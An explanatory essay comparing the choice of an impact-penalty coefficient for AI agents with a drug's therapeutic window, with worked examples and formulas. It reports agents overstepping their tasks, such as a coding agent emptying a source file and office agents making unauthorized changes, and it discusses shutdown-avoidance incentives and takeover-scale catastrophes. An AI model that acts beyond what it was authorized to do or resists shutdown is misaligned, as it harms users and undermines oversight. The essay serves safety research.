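# The therapeutic window as a guide to setting impact penalties on AI agents

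## What are an impact penalty and a therapeutic window?

An impact penalty is a term that designers subtract from an AI agent's reward in proportion to how much the agent changes the world compared with a baseline, usually the world as it would be if the agent did nothing. Researchers began proposing such penalties in the mid-2010s to prevent side effects, which are changes an agent causes that its task did not call for. The penalty is multiplied by a coefficient, λ, which sets its weight relative to the task reward. If λ is very small, the agent does its task but causes as much damage as it would without the penalty. The agent does nothing if λ is very large, because the penalty for almost every action exceeds the reward.

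Pharmacologists have worked on a similar problem for about a century. A drug's therapeutic window is the range of doses, or of concentrations in the blood, at which the drug works without unacceptable toxicity. A dose below this range leaves the patient ill, and a dose above it risks poisoning. Comparing the two problems is a way of thinking about how to choose λ, but it is not an established method.

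### The robot and the vase

Many agents are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behavior to collect more of it. Such an agent has no reason to protect anything that the reward leaves out. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its direct path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because going around takes longer and breaking the vase doesn't reduce the reward.

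Subtracting points for broken vases would not discourage the agent from shorting out electrical sockets or damaging walls, and Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could list every such disruption in advance. One of their alternatives was to penalize change to the environment in general. They thought this might help because the present state of a room may already reflect what people want, so an accidental disturbance is more likely to make it worse than better.

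Agents built on language models now do much the same thing to files. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a coding agent must append one text file to another and renumber the lines, using a script that people can run several times without merging the same text twice. The agent merged the files correctly but then emptied the source file so that nothing remained to merge again, though nobody had asked it to change that file. Across 150 such tasks, frontier agents completed 95% on average, but only 37% without causing the harm that each task tested for. That gap overstates the danger in ordinary use, since Chen and colleagues searched for and kept small, innocent rewordings that led weaker agents to cause harm.

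*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a lower rate for office work, though its tasks also contain deliberate traps. Agents running on 11 models handled email, calendars and support tickets. They met the user's goal in 89.2% of runs and made a change the user had not authorized in 15.2%. In a typical case, an agent answers a customer's email, as requested, and also posts a comment on an internal ticket about the same incident. The test counts unauthorized changes regardless of how much harm they caused, so some may have been harmless.

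Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wrote down the general form of the remedy. With λ as the coefficient, it reads:

U = u − λR

Here u measures success at the task, R measures impact, and U is the total the agent tries to maximize. Armstrong and Levinstein wanted u to have a ceiling the agent could nearly reach without much difficulty, but put no ceiling on R. Without a ceiling on u, a powerful agent might find a gain at its task large enough to outweigh the penalty for any amount of disruption.

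As an invented example of how λ works, suppose the direct path earns the robot a task reward of 1.0 and has an impact of 0.5, because it breaks the vase. The detour earns 0.9, because it takes longer, and has an impact of 0.05. Standing still earns 0 and has no impact. At λ = 0.1, the direct path scores 0.95 and the detour 0.895, so the robot breaks the vase. At λ = 1, the scores are 0.5 and 0.85, so the robot takes the detour. At λ = 20, they are −9 and −0.1, both worse than standing still, so the robot never moves the box. The robot switches from the direct path to the detour at λ ≈ 0.22, and from the detour to standing still at λ = 18.

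A penalty allows an irreversible change when the reward is large enough, whereas a ban, though simpler, would forbid all such changes. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with an omelette. Breaking eggs is as irreversible as breaking a vase, so an agent forbidden from doing anything irreversible could never make an omelette, however high the reward. Under a penalty, the large reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs, while the few seconds saved by walking through the vase do not outweigh the penalty for breaking it. The penalty itself contains no information about which changes the designer wanted, so the agent can separate eggs from vases only if λ is high enough to protect the vase and low enough to permit breaking the eggs.

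### Change compared with what?

An agent can measure its impact by comparing the present state of the world with the starting state. Amodei and colleagues called this a very naive approach, because the world also changes by itself and the agent would resist those changes too. Krakovna and colleagues showed the problem in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish toward a hungry customer and the agent's only task is to walk to a certain square. Eating the sushi would count as an irreversible change from the starting state, so the agent takes the dish off the belt before the customer can have it.

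Comparing with a world in which the agent never acted removes that incentive, because the customer eats the sushi in that world too. Armstrong and Levinstein chose a strict version, in which nobody ever managed to switch the AI on. To give that world a definite probability, they imagined sending the "on" signal along a wire through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI then compares the future it expects if the signal arrived with the future it would expect if the signal had been blocked.

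This baseline causes a different problem, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. Suppose a vase is on a conveyor belt and will smash at the end, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase departs from the baseline, and the agent is penalized for it at every step from then on. The agent therefore scores highest by rescuing the vase, collecting the reward, and putting the vase back on the belt.

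*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced a baseline that avoids both faults. At each step, the agent compares acting now with doing nothing now, starting from its current state. It is penalized once for each change, when it makes the change, and gains nothing by undoing it later. However, this comparison can miss delayed effects. When an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is not yet broken, and by the time it falls, it would break even if the agent did nothing. The fix is to project two futures, one after the action and one after doing nothing, with the agent passive from then on in both, and compare what happens in each.

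"Doing nothing" also has to be defined carefully. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box is hardly passive. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that work on side effects uses the baseline to measure impact, not to judge how well the agent performs.

### How much change?

The second part of an impact penalty is a measure of distance from the baseline. Armstrong and Levinstein suggested picking millions or even billions of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The penalty is the largest change that turning the AI on makes to the probability of any combination of their values. An AI that tried to take over the world could hardly avoid disturbing some of them. But the result depends on how the world is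 described. Amodei and colleagues gave the example of a spinning fan, which can be described as a constant feature of the room or as something that is always changing.

Later measures are based on what the agent has made possible or impossible. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability, which measures how much harder the agent has made it to reach each possible state of the world, compared with the baseline, and averages the result across all states. Breaking a vase puts every state with that vase intact out of reach, and breaking a hundred vases puts many more out of reach, so the penalty grows with the damage.

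Turner and colleagues generalized this into attainable utility preservation (AUP), an impact penalty that measures change in the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals. The designer picks some auxiliary goals, each with its own reward. For each goal i, the quantity Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could still collect if, in situation s, it took action a and from then on pursued goal i as well as possible, with later rewards counting for slightly less. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. Then:

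PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

SCALE(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

AUP reward = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

In the last line, R(s, a) is the ordinary task reward. The penalty adds up how far the action moves each auxiliary goal, in either direction, compared with doing nothing. Dividing by the scale term is necessary because the units of an auxiliary reward are arbitrary. Multiplying all the auxiliary rewards by ten would make both the penalty and the scale term ten times larger, so the agent's behavior would stay the same.

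The robot's impact of 0.5 could be calculated as follows, again with invented numbers. Suppose the auxiliary goals are to put flowers in the vase, reach the far door and keep the floor dry. If the robot stands still, it could still get 8, 6 and 6 from these goals, a total of 20. Walking through the vase cuts the first value to 0, raises the second to 7 because the robot is nearer the door, and lowers the third to 5. The absolute changes of 8, 1 and 1 sum to 10, which divided by 20 gives 0.5. The detour changes only the value for the door goal, from 6 to 7, so its impact is 0.05.

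Turner and colleagues penalize gains in an agent's ability to achieve goals as well as losses, so even moving nearer the door incurs a penalty. They include gains to discourage the agent from avoiding shutdown. An agent that has been switched off can achieve nothing, so avoiding shutdown raises its ability to achieve nearly every goal. If only losses were penalized, the agent could avoid shutdown without penalty.

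The auxiliary goals don't have to include what the designer wants. Spilled paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor, and a broken machine interferes with making anything the machine could produce, so an agent that keeps many goals achievable will probably keep the designer's goal achievable too. In small simulated worlds, even randomly generated auxiliary goals were enough to make the agent careful.

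### Doses, and who responds to them

The same dose of a drug will produce a response in some people and not in others. Pharmacologists choose a yes-or-no outcome, such as "the patient is asleep", and plot the share of people who reach it against the dose. This dose-response curve is usually S-shaped, because almost nobody responds at the lowest doses, the share climbs steeply through the middle, and it levels off once nearly everyone has responded. (Another kind of dose-response curve plots the size of the effect instead of the number of people who have it.) In *Dose-Response Relationships*, Farinde lists the features that distinguish one drug's curve from another's, which are its position along the dose axis, its maximum height, and its steepness, which matters a great deal for safety.

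The ED50, or median effective dose, is the dose at which half of the people show the wanted effect. The TD50, taken from a second curve, is the dose at which half of them show a chosen toxic effect. Using the halfway point goes back to J. W. Trevan, who in 1927 objected to the "minimal lethal dose" then in use. According to Deranged Physiology's *Therapeutic index, ED50, TD50 and LD50*, a study guide for doctors training in intensive care, Trevan complained that the term had no fixed meaning and proposed the dose that kills half of a large group of animals, using data from 370 mice injected with cocaine. The median is a more stable measure because it hardly depends on any single animal, whereas the smallest dose that kills depends on the most sensitive one.

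The therapeutic index is the median toxic dose divided by the median effective dose, or TD50/ED50. UC Davis' *Therapeutic Index* gives the example of a drug with a TD50 of 200 mg and an ED50 of 20 mg, which has an index of 10 and which a clinician would consider safer than a drug with an index of 3. Most drugs have an index of 100 or more, according to Open Education Alberta's *Therapeutic index*, though several common ones fall below 10. Some authors use the median lethal dose instead of the median toxic dose, and Farinde divides the minimum toxic concentration by the median effective concentration, so figures from different books are not always comparable.

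Even under one definition, a drug has no single therapeutic index, because both medians depend on which outcomes are chosen. The effective dose of an antibiotic, for example, depends on whether "effective" means that bacteria stop growing or that the patient recovers. Deranged Physiology also points out that this approach doesn't work for some toxic effects. A tiny amount of a drug can cause anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, in a susceptible person, but no amount causes it in anyone else, so a TD50 for this reaction is meaningless.

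The therapeutic window is more practical than the index because it shows which doses to give. Textbooks often describe it in terms of the drug's level in the blood. Thompson Rivers University's *Examining a Drug’s Effects* places the window between the minimum effective concentration, the lowest level in the blood plasma at which the drug works, and the minimum toxic concentration, the level at which it begins to be toxic. Blood levels are a better guide than the size of the tablet because they change over time. After a single conventional dose, as *Controlled Drug Delivery Systems* describes, the level rises and then falls exponentially, and it may not stay in the window long enough to do much good.

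The two concentrations might be fairly definite for one patient but not for a population, since people differ. Deranged Physiology criticizes textbook definitions for leaving open what an acceptable minimum would be. To set the window's limits, someone has to decide how much harm to accept, for example whether a dose counts as toxic when it harms 1% of patients or 10%. Doses on either side of the window can cause serious harm, as with warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Mandell, in *Balancing Treatment Benefits and Adverse Effects*, notes that patients who get too little have a higher risk of complications such as stroke, and those who get too much have a higher risk of bleeding.

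### Two drugs with the same index

The index uses only the middle of each curve, so it can make two very different drugs look alike. Two invented drugs, A and B, both have an ED50 of 10 mg and a TD50 of 40 mg, which gives each an index of 4. Drug A has steep curves because its patients need and tolerate similar doses, while drug B has shallow curves because its patients vary widely in both.

| Dose | A: patients helped | A: patients harmed | B: patients helped | B: patients harmed |
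|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mg | 0.4% | about 0% | 20% | 1.5% |
| 10 mg | 50% | about 0% | 50% | 6% |
| 20 mg | 99.6% | 0.4% | 80% | 20% |
| 40 mg | about 100% | 50% | 94% | 50% |

At 20 mg, drug A is close to ideal. The same dose of drug B harms one patient in five and does nothing for another one in five. Raising the dose to help those who don't respond harms more of the others, and lowering it to protect sensitive patients leaves more people without any benefit. Because some patients need a dose of B that harms others, no single dose is safe and effective for the whole group.

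The two curves for a single drug can differ in steepness. Deranged Physiology notes that textbooks tend to draw them parallel, though there is no scientific reason they should be. It illustrates this with two drugs that have equal therapeutic indices. One kills about 10% of patients at the dose that helps half of them, while the other kills nobody at that dose but quickly becomes lethal above it.

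A stricter ratio divides TD1, the dose toxic to 1% of people, by ED99, the dose effective in 99%. UC Davis calls this the margin of safety and presents it as a way around the therapeutic index's failure to account for slope. When the ratio is above 1, there are doses that help at least 99% of patients and harm at most 1%. For drug A, TD1 is 22.5 mg and ED99 is 17.8 mg, a ratio of about 1.27, so a narrow range of such doses exists. For drug B, TD1 is 4 mg and ED99 is 99.5 mg, a ratio of 0.04.

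The gap between the two measures follows from the shape of the curves. The table assumes that the share of people who respond to a dose d is dʰ/(dʰ + Dʰ), where D is the median dose and h sets the steepness (8 for drug A, 2 for drug B). For curves of this form,

TD1/ED99 = (TD50/ED50) / 99^(2/h)

With h = 2 the divisor is 99, so a drug with curves as shallow as B's would need an index of 99 to bring the stricter ratio up to 1. Even an index of 100 can therefore leave almost no margin.

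The stricter ratio also has practical faults. Some drugs have no ED99, because no dose works in 99% of people. A mild rash in 1% of patients may not be worth avoiding. On the other hand, as Deranged Physiology points out, finding a TD1 does not require doses that poison half the test subjects. However, measuring an effect that occurs in 1% of subjects takes far more of them than measuring one that occurs in half.

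### One number between too little and too much

The robot's designer has to choose a single value for λ, just as a doctor starting a patient on warfarin has to choose a single dose. Both know that the value can be too low or too high, but neither can work out the right one from the definition of λ or of a dose.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, describe the designer's difficulty: "too little permits unsafe actions; too much paralyzes the agent." They add that AUP as first proposed offers no principled way to choose λ to meet a given safety target. Turner and colleagues interpret λ, loosely, as the degree to which the designer suspects that the task reward is wrong. This interpretation is sensible, but a designer who is fairly suspicious still does not know whether to set λ to 0.1 or 10.

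A penalty can leave some harm in place and also make an agent less helpful, well before the agent stops working. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) reports on language-model agents that could do favors for one team at the expense of an absent team. A penalty on favors that hurt the absent team cut the rate of harm among favors set up as traps from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also cut the share of all favors that the agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. Results from a single penalty setting can't show whether a stronger penalty would have been better, because that depends on how steeply each figure falls as the penalty rises.

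Choosing λ was easy in the example of the robot and the vase because every reward and impact was given. Any λ between 0.22 and 18 sends the robot around the vase. Designers of real agents rarely know those numbers beforehand. Armstrong and Levinstein considered starting with a λ so large that the AI does nothing and lowering it until the AI does something useful, but they doubted that this was safe.

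## What counts as the dose, the benefit and the poisoning?

To compare an impact penalty to a drug, we have to decide which quantity is the dose. It could be the strength of the penalty, λ, or the permitted impact, which is the amount of change the agent may cause. A stronger penalty permits less impact, so an overdose is too strong a penalty under the first choice and too weak a penalty under the second.

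### Two ways to match the terms

If the penalty is the drug, the illness is the agent's tendency to cause side effects, and an overdose leaves the agent idle. The drug can also be the impact the agent is permitted, in which case the illness is a task that needs doing and an overdose lets the agent do damage.

| | The penalty is the drug | Permitted impact is the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | λ | How much the agent may change |
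| Too little | Side effects continue | No work gets done |
| Benefit | Fewer side effects | Useful work |
| Poisoning | An idle agent | Side effects |

Both columns describe the same control. Instead of subtracting a penalty, a designer could tell the agent to earn as much task reward as it can without exceeding a fixed amount of impact. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that λ can be read as the Lagrange multiplier of such a limit, so the penalty and the limit lead to the same behavior, and raising λ has the same effect as tightening the limit. The robot takes the detour around the vase at any λ between 0.22 and 18, and it would also do so under any limit on impact from 0.05 up to just below 0.5.

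Researchers have also used penalties to choose doses of real drugs, where a larger λ means a lower dose. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) used a model of how well the antipsychotic aripiprazole relieves symptoms at each dose, and looked for the dose that maximized expected benefit minus λ times expected harm. The best dose was 19.3 mg a day with no penalty and 17.3 mg at λ = 100. They found that a dose somewhat below the unpenalized optimum could cut harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the benefit. "Harm" here covers only patients whose symptoms would have improved more without the drug, so it leaves out most adverse effects.

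*Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning for Phase I Dose Allocation* (2026) describes an agent that assigns doses in simulated early drug trials. The agent loses reward when patients suffer a dose-limiting toxicity, an adverse effect defined in advance as severe enough to stop a trial from raising the dose. Without this penalty, the agent explored doses more aggressively, and the fraction of patients counted as unsafe rose from about 18% to between 32% and 36%. But it also picked the correct dose slightly more often, about 60% of the time instead of 56%, and wrongly stopped fewer trials.

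### Which end is the cautious one?

A drug trial starts at a low dose because a very low dose is almost the same as no drug, which is safe for a healthy body. A cautious designer has to start with a high λ instead, because an agent with a very low λ is almost the same as an agent with no penalty, and an agent with no penalty breaks the vase.

The conflict disappears if we treat permitted impact as the drug. Starting with a high λ means permitting very little impact at first, just as a drug trial starts with a low dose. Turner and colleagues suggest lowering λ until the agent becomes effective, to reduce the risk of deploying one that isn't careful enough.

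Each way of matching the terms is useful for a different purpose. Below, "dose" means λ when we discuss how agents respond to different settings or how wide the usable range is, because designers set λ and researchers report it in experiments. It means permitted impact when we discuss the order in which to try settings, so that "start low" means the same thing for agents and for drugs.

### The working range

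The working range is the set of coefficients at which the agent does useful work and also keeps harm below a stated limit. Let H(λ) be the violation rate, the share of the agent's steps or tasks in which a defined harm occurs, and let W(λ) be the share of tasks it completes. The designer chooses a harm limit h and a minimum amount of useful work w. Then:

working range = all λ for which H(λ) ≤ h and W(λ) ≥ w

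range ratio = upper limit / lower limit

If harm and work both fall as λ rises, the lower limit is the smallest λ that satisfies the harm limit, and the upper limit is the largest λ at which the agent still does enough work. The range ratio, which is the upper limit divided by the lower, is the counterpart of a drug's therapeutic index. For the robot with the vase, it is 18 / 0.22, or about 81.

Both limits depend on choices that no experiment can make. Suppose a designer tests an agent at five settings, with these invented results:

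| λ | Violation rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30% | 95% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 92% |
| 1 | 4% | 85% |
| 3 | 1% | 70% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 30% |

If the designer accepts a violation rate of 10% and requires the agent to complete 70% of its tasks, the working range of λ runs from 0.3 to 3 among the tested settings, a ratio of 10. Lowering the accepted violation rate to 4% raises the bottom of the range to 1 and cuts the ratio to 3. At 1%, only λ = 3 remains. If the designer then requires 85% of tasks, no setting qualifies. The agent is the same in all four cases, so the ratio means little without the two limits the designer chose.

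Designers could avoid these choices by copying the therapeutic index and dividing the λ that stops half of the work by the λ that prevents half of the harm. This ratio would be easier to compare between agents but, like the therapeutic index, would not reflect how steep the two curves are. It also would not show whether the remaining half of the harm is acceptable.

Real results also show the effect of the harm limit. *TherapyGym* (2026) reports on a therapy chatbot trained with a penalty for four kinds of unsafe response. The violation rate was 43% at λ = 0 and 13% at λ = 0.1, while settings of 0.2 and 1.0 often made training unstable. A designer with a harm limit of 15% could use λ = 0.1, but one with a limit of 10% could use none of the four settings. This is not an impact penalty, because it targets listed harms instead of change in general. The problem at the higher settings was also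 failed training, not a chatbot that refused to act.

A stronger penalty doesn't always reduce harm. *BSO* (2026) describes a small language model trained with eight sizes of safety penalty, from 5 to 50. Small penalties hardly made the model more harmless, and a penalty of 30 gave the best balance between harmlessness and helpfulness. The largest penalties made the model avoid risky answers more often but no more harmless overall. If harm rises again at high λ, the upper limit has to exclude those settings too, even if the agent is still doing enough work.

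### Why λ has no natural unit

A milligram of warfarin is the same amount in every hospital. A λ of 0.1 has no fixed meaning, because its strength depends on how many points the designer gives for the task. Turner and colleagues proved that if a designer multiplies the task reward by a positive number c, multiplying λ by c as well keeps the agent's best behavior the same. Writing R for the task reward and P for the scaled penalty, the reason is short:

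cR − (cλ)P = c(R − λP)

Multiplying the rewards and the penalty weight by the same number c makes every option's total c times larger, so the best option stays the same. If the robot earned 100 points instead of 1 for the direct path, and 90 instead of 0.9 for the detour, its working range would run from about 22 to 1,800. With a penalty weight also 100 times larger, the robot would behave exactly as before, and the top of the range would still be 81 times the bottom.

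The reward directly fixes the upper limit, as in the simulated worlds where Turner and colleagues tested AUP. In most of them, the agent earned 1 point for reaching a goal square, which also ended the episode. After that the agent could achieve none of its auxiliary goals, so the penalty for finishing was as large as the scale term and the total for finishing was 1 − λ. At any λ above 1, the agent never finished. If the goal had been worth 10 points, the cutoff would have been 10.

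λ also has to convert units of impact into units of reward, as Lindner and colleagues note. Turner and colleagues ran AUP at λ = 0.67 and relative reachability at λ = 0.2 on the same tasks. These numbers don't show which penalty was stricter, because the two methods measure different things.

Dividing the upper limit by the lower limit cancels any constant factor in the reward or the penalty, so the range ratio can be compared across systems even when λ can't. The systems must still use similar measures of impact. If the designer squared the robot's impact before applying λ, the detour's impact would fall from 0.05 to 0.0025 and the direct path's from 0.5 to 0.25. The working range would then run from about 0.40 to 360, a ratio of 891, although the robot would have the same three options and switch between them in the same order.

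### The dose and the blood level

A doctor chooses the dose, but the patient's body determines how much of the drug ends up in the blood. Similarly, a designer chooses λ, but the agent and its surroundings determine how much impact results. However, a larger dose raises the blood level, while a larger λ lowers the impact.

The same λ can lead to different results. At λ = 1, the robot takes the detour, with an impact of 0.05. In a corridor too narrow for a detour, it can only walk through the vase, for a total of 0.5, or stand still, for a total of 0. It chooses the higher total and breaks the vase, so its impact is ten times higher at the same λ. Doctors deal with similar variation in some drugs by measuring the level in the blood, and a designer would need to measure impact as well as set λ.

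### When doing nothing does harm

Calling an idle agent "poisoned" exaggerates the problem in most cases. A patient who has taken too much of a drug may not recover. A robot that never moves the box wastes time and money, but the box and the vase are intact, and the designer can lower λ and try again. A designer can start with a high λ mainly because exceeding the upper limit usually does less harm than falling below the lower one.

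Some tasks are exceptions because stopping is dangerous. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) gives the example of an agent driving a car. If the agent compares each action with doing nothing, it may conclude that letting go of the wheel is the least disruptive choice. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) describes the same problem for a car entering a curve, and extends it to any task that is harmful to interrupt. Lindner and colleagues add that comparing with a world in which the agent never acted doesn't always help, because the agent may have taken over from a human driver when the car was already moving.

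In these cases, a higher λ can make things worse. AUP defines the penalty for doing nothing as zero, however much damage follows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car can achieve auxiliary goals worth 20 if the agent steers through the curve, but only 1 if the agent lets go and crashes. Steering then changes what the car can achieve by 19, and dividing by the scale term, which is 1, gives a penalty of 19. If steering earns a task reward of 1 and letting go earns 0, the agent prefers to crash at any λ above about 0.05. This happens because AUP penalizes gains in ability, and steering safely counts as a large gain compared with crashing.

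The usual remedy is to compare the agent with something better than an idle agent. Richens and colleagues use a definition of harm from philosophy, under which an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. They compare the action with a default, which can be a placebo or standard medical care instead of no action. In their example, a disease kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, half of whom survive anyway. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% of patients alive, but the second kills people who would have lived without treatment, and they make up 10% of all patients.

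The choice of default also determines whether an agent that lets go of the wheel counts as causing harm or merely failing to prevent it. Letting go causes a crash if the default is a competent driver, but changes nothing if the default is an idle agent. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows the same choice, subtracting λ times the rate of harm relative to either a fixed action or a baseline policy. But Lindner and colleagues note that writing a safe baseline policy requires expert knowledge and a lot of time, and isn't always possible.

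If an idle agent can cause harm, the upper limit of the working range must be set so that the agent stays within the harm limit and still does the minimum useful work. This makes the comparison with warfarin closer, because too low a dose of warfarin can also injure patients.

### Earlier uses of the comparison

Others have applied dosing terms to AI safety, though not to choosing λ for an impact penalty. Failure-First, a research project on AI in robots and other systems, proposes a "therapeutic index" that divides the harm a safety measure prevents by the harm it causes. The project's values for this index are illustrative estimates, not measurements.

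*Alignment Backfire* (2026) treats the share of aligned agents in a group of language-model agents as the dose. Across 16 languages, a larger share went with a proportionally higher score on a measure the paper calls dissociation, with no threshold below which the effect was absent. The paper concludes that "there is no safe dose." This is too strong if "safe" means "within an acceptable limit", as it does for most drugs. A harm that grows steadily from zero stays below any given limit at a small enough dose. Whether that dose is also large enough to be useful depends on how quickly the benefit grows.

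## When does a safe and useful range of penalties exist?

A designer who lowers λ until the agent starts to work assumes that the agent's first useful behavior will also be harmless. This was true of the robot with the vase, which took the detour long before λ was low enough for it to break anything. Armstrong and Levinstein gave two reasons why it might not be true of a powerful AI.

One problem is that designers know so little about the right value of λ that they don't know how fast to lower it. They might lower it a million times while the AI does nothing, then skip the whole safe zone and reach a dangerous value on the next step. Armstrong and Levinstein illustrated this with two dials. The left-hand dial has a wide safe zone between the settings at which the AI does nothing and those at which it is dangerous. They suspected that people intuitively picture this dial, but the real one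 may be like the right-hand dial, which has no such wide zone. A designer who starts where the AI does nothing can't tell which dial it is.

The other reason, which they called the central failure, is that there may be no safe zone. People who learn that the AI has done something may report and comment on it, which could affect economic policy, philosophy and the future development of AI. If the AI can predict those effects and the penalty counts them, every useful action has a large impact. The AI then either does nothing or changes a great deal, and smaller steps don't help.

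Naiff and Goel add that a safe range may exist but be unstable. A designer may also wrongly believe that the agent is still within that range, because the agent may foresee long-term effects that the designer does not.

### Three plans

A small example shows when the safe zone disappears. Suppose an agent can do nothing, carry out a reasonable plan or cause a catastrophe. Each option has an impact and a utility, which is the total task reward it earns. Both are 0 for doing nothing. The reasonable plan has utility u_r and impact I_r, and the catastrophe has a higher utility, u_c, and a higher impact, I_c. The agent picks the option with the highest value of utility minus λ times impact.

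The reasonable plan beats doing nothing when u_r − λI_r > 0, which gives the upper limit:

λ < u_r / I_r

It beats the catastrophe when u_r − λI_r > u_c − λI_c, which gives the lower limit:

λ > (u_c − u_r) / (I_c − I_r)

A working range exists if the lower limit is below the upper limit. After some canceling, this condition becomes:

u_r / I_r > u_c / I_c

The reasonable plan can earn less than the catastrophe, but it has to earn more per unit of impact.

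With u_r = 0.6, I_r = 1 and u_c = 1, a catastrophe with an impact of 10 gives a working range for λ from 0.044 to 0.6, so the upper limit is 13.5 times the lower. If the catastrophe has an impact of only 1.5, the lower limit is 0.8, above the upper limit of 0.6, so the range is empty. As the designer lowers λ, the agent does nothing until λ falls to 0.67 and then chooses the catastrophe, because the reasonable plan doesn't have the highest score at any λ.

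Dividing the upper limit by the lower limit gives:

range ratio = u_r / (u_c − u_r) × (I_c / I_r − 1)

The range is wide if the catastrophe earns little more than the reasonable plan or has much more impact. Both were true of the robot with the vase, which is why its ratio was as high as 81.

Choosing λ is difficult only when the harmful plan earns extra reward. If it earns none, the lower limit is zero and even a tiny penalty prevents the harm. For example, an agent rewarded only for answering a customer's email gains nothing by also commenting on an internal ticket, so any penalty that counts the comment would discourage it.

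The range ratio also shows how to avoid Armstrong and Levinstein's million wasted steps. Suppose the working range runs from 0.044 to 0.6, and a designer starts at λ = 1,000,000 and subtracts 1 each time. After 999,999 steps, λ is 1 and the agent is still idle, and the next step removes the penalty completely. A designer who halves λ each time reaches 0.48, inside the range, after 21 steps. Halving can't skip a range whose ratio is greater than 2, but it could skip a narrower one, so the designer has to know before starting whether the ratio is greater than 2.

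The lower limit depends on differences between the two plans, not on the catastrophe alone. Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2020), explains why in *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?* with an example about odd jobs. Mowing a lawn pays $20 for one hour, and a newspaper route pays $45 for four. The route averages $11.25 an hour, so it may look worthwhile to someone who values an hour at $10. But it pays only $25 more than mowing for three more hours of work, or $8.33 an hour, so that person should mow the lawn.

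A good reasonable plan makes a catastrophe less attractive in the same way. If no reasonable plan were available, the agent would choose a catastrophe with an impact of 10 over doing nothing at any λ below 0.1. With the reasonable plan available, it chooses the catastrophe only when λ is below 0.044.

### Why the reward needs a ceiling

The lower limit rises without bound as the catastrophe becomes more rewarding. In the example, a catastrophe with an impact of 10 would leave no working range if it were worth more than 6. Donald Hobson, commenting on TurnTrout's post, imagined a plan with an impact of 10⁵⁰ and a utility of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which would probably involve taking over the universe. λ would have to be about 10⁹⁵⁰ to make that plan unattractive, and no ordinary task would then be worth doing. Hobson concluded that a fixed limit on impact would be better than a coefficient.

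TurnTrout replied that the argument assumes utility between 0 and 1. A plan with an impact of 10⁵⁰ could therefore have at most 0.4 more utility than the reasonable plan, and the agent would choose it only if λ were below about 4 × 10⁻⁵¹.

The ceiling on utility also has to be low enough for the reasonable plan to come close to it. Suppose an agent's utility rises steadily with the number of paperclips it makes, up to 1 for a million, and the designer would be happy with a thousand. The reasonable plan then has a utility of 0.001, so a working range exists only if the catastrophe has more than a thousand times the impact of the reasonable plan. If the designer lowers the ceiling to a thousand paperclips, the reasonable plan has nearly the maximum utility, and the catastrophe needs only slightly more impact than the reasonable plan for a working range to exist. This is why Armstrong and Levinstein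 wanted a ceiling that is easy to reach.

An agent whose utility is near the maximum may still find small gains, for example by making extra sure that nobody takes its thousand paperclips. But if the reasonable plan already has a utility of 0.99, a catastrophic plan can add at most 0.01, so even a small λ is enough to prevent it.

### Choosing λ from four numbers

Designers of a capable agent can't list its plans and calculate the score of each. TurnTrout proved that four estimates can be enough to show that a safe and useful range exists, provided that utility lies between 0 and 1. The estimates are the smallest impact of any catastrophe, the largest impact of any reasonable plan, and the utilities of the best and worst reasonable plans. For a trained agent, utility is its total reward over a course of action, and impact is its total penalty before multiplying by λ. Later amounts count for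 slightly less in these totals.

Suppose reasonable plans have impacts of at most 1 and utilities from 0.4 to 0.7, and every catastrophe has an impact of at least 10. At λ = 0.3, the best reasonable plan scores at least 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. No plan with a utility below 0.4 can beat it, even one with no impact at all, so the agent will do acceptable work. A catastrophe earns at most 0.6 more than a reasonable plan and has at least 9 more impact, so it can't win until λ falls below 0.6/9, or 0.067. Every λ between 0.067 and 0.3 is therefore safe and useful, a range ratio of 4.5. The general formula, with u_best and u_worst for the two utilities, is:

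guaranteed ratio = (I_c / I_r − 1) × (u_best − u_worst) / (1 − u_worst)

TurnTrout states the result as a buffer, which is the range ratio minus 1. The post gives a buffer of 4.5 for this example, but its definition gives 3.5.

With these four numbers, a designer can start at λ = 0.3 instead of working down from a very high value. Because utility can't exceed 1, the result doesn't depend on how many other plans exist or on how much the task reward overvalues a catastrophe.

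The guarantee requires some tolerance for mediocre plans. If the designer accepts only plans with utilities from 0.65 to 0.7, the guaranteed ratio in the example falls to 1.3. If the best available plan has a utility of 0.45 and the worst acceptable one 0.4, the ratio is 0.75, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a working range, even though catastrophes still have ten times the impact. A working range may exist anyway, but the designer can't establish that from the four numbers.

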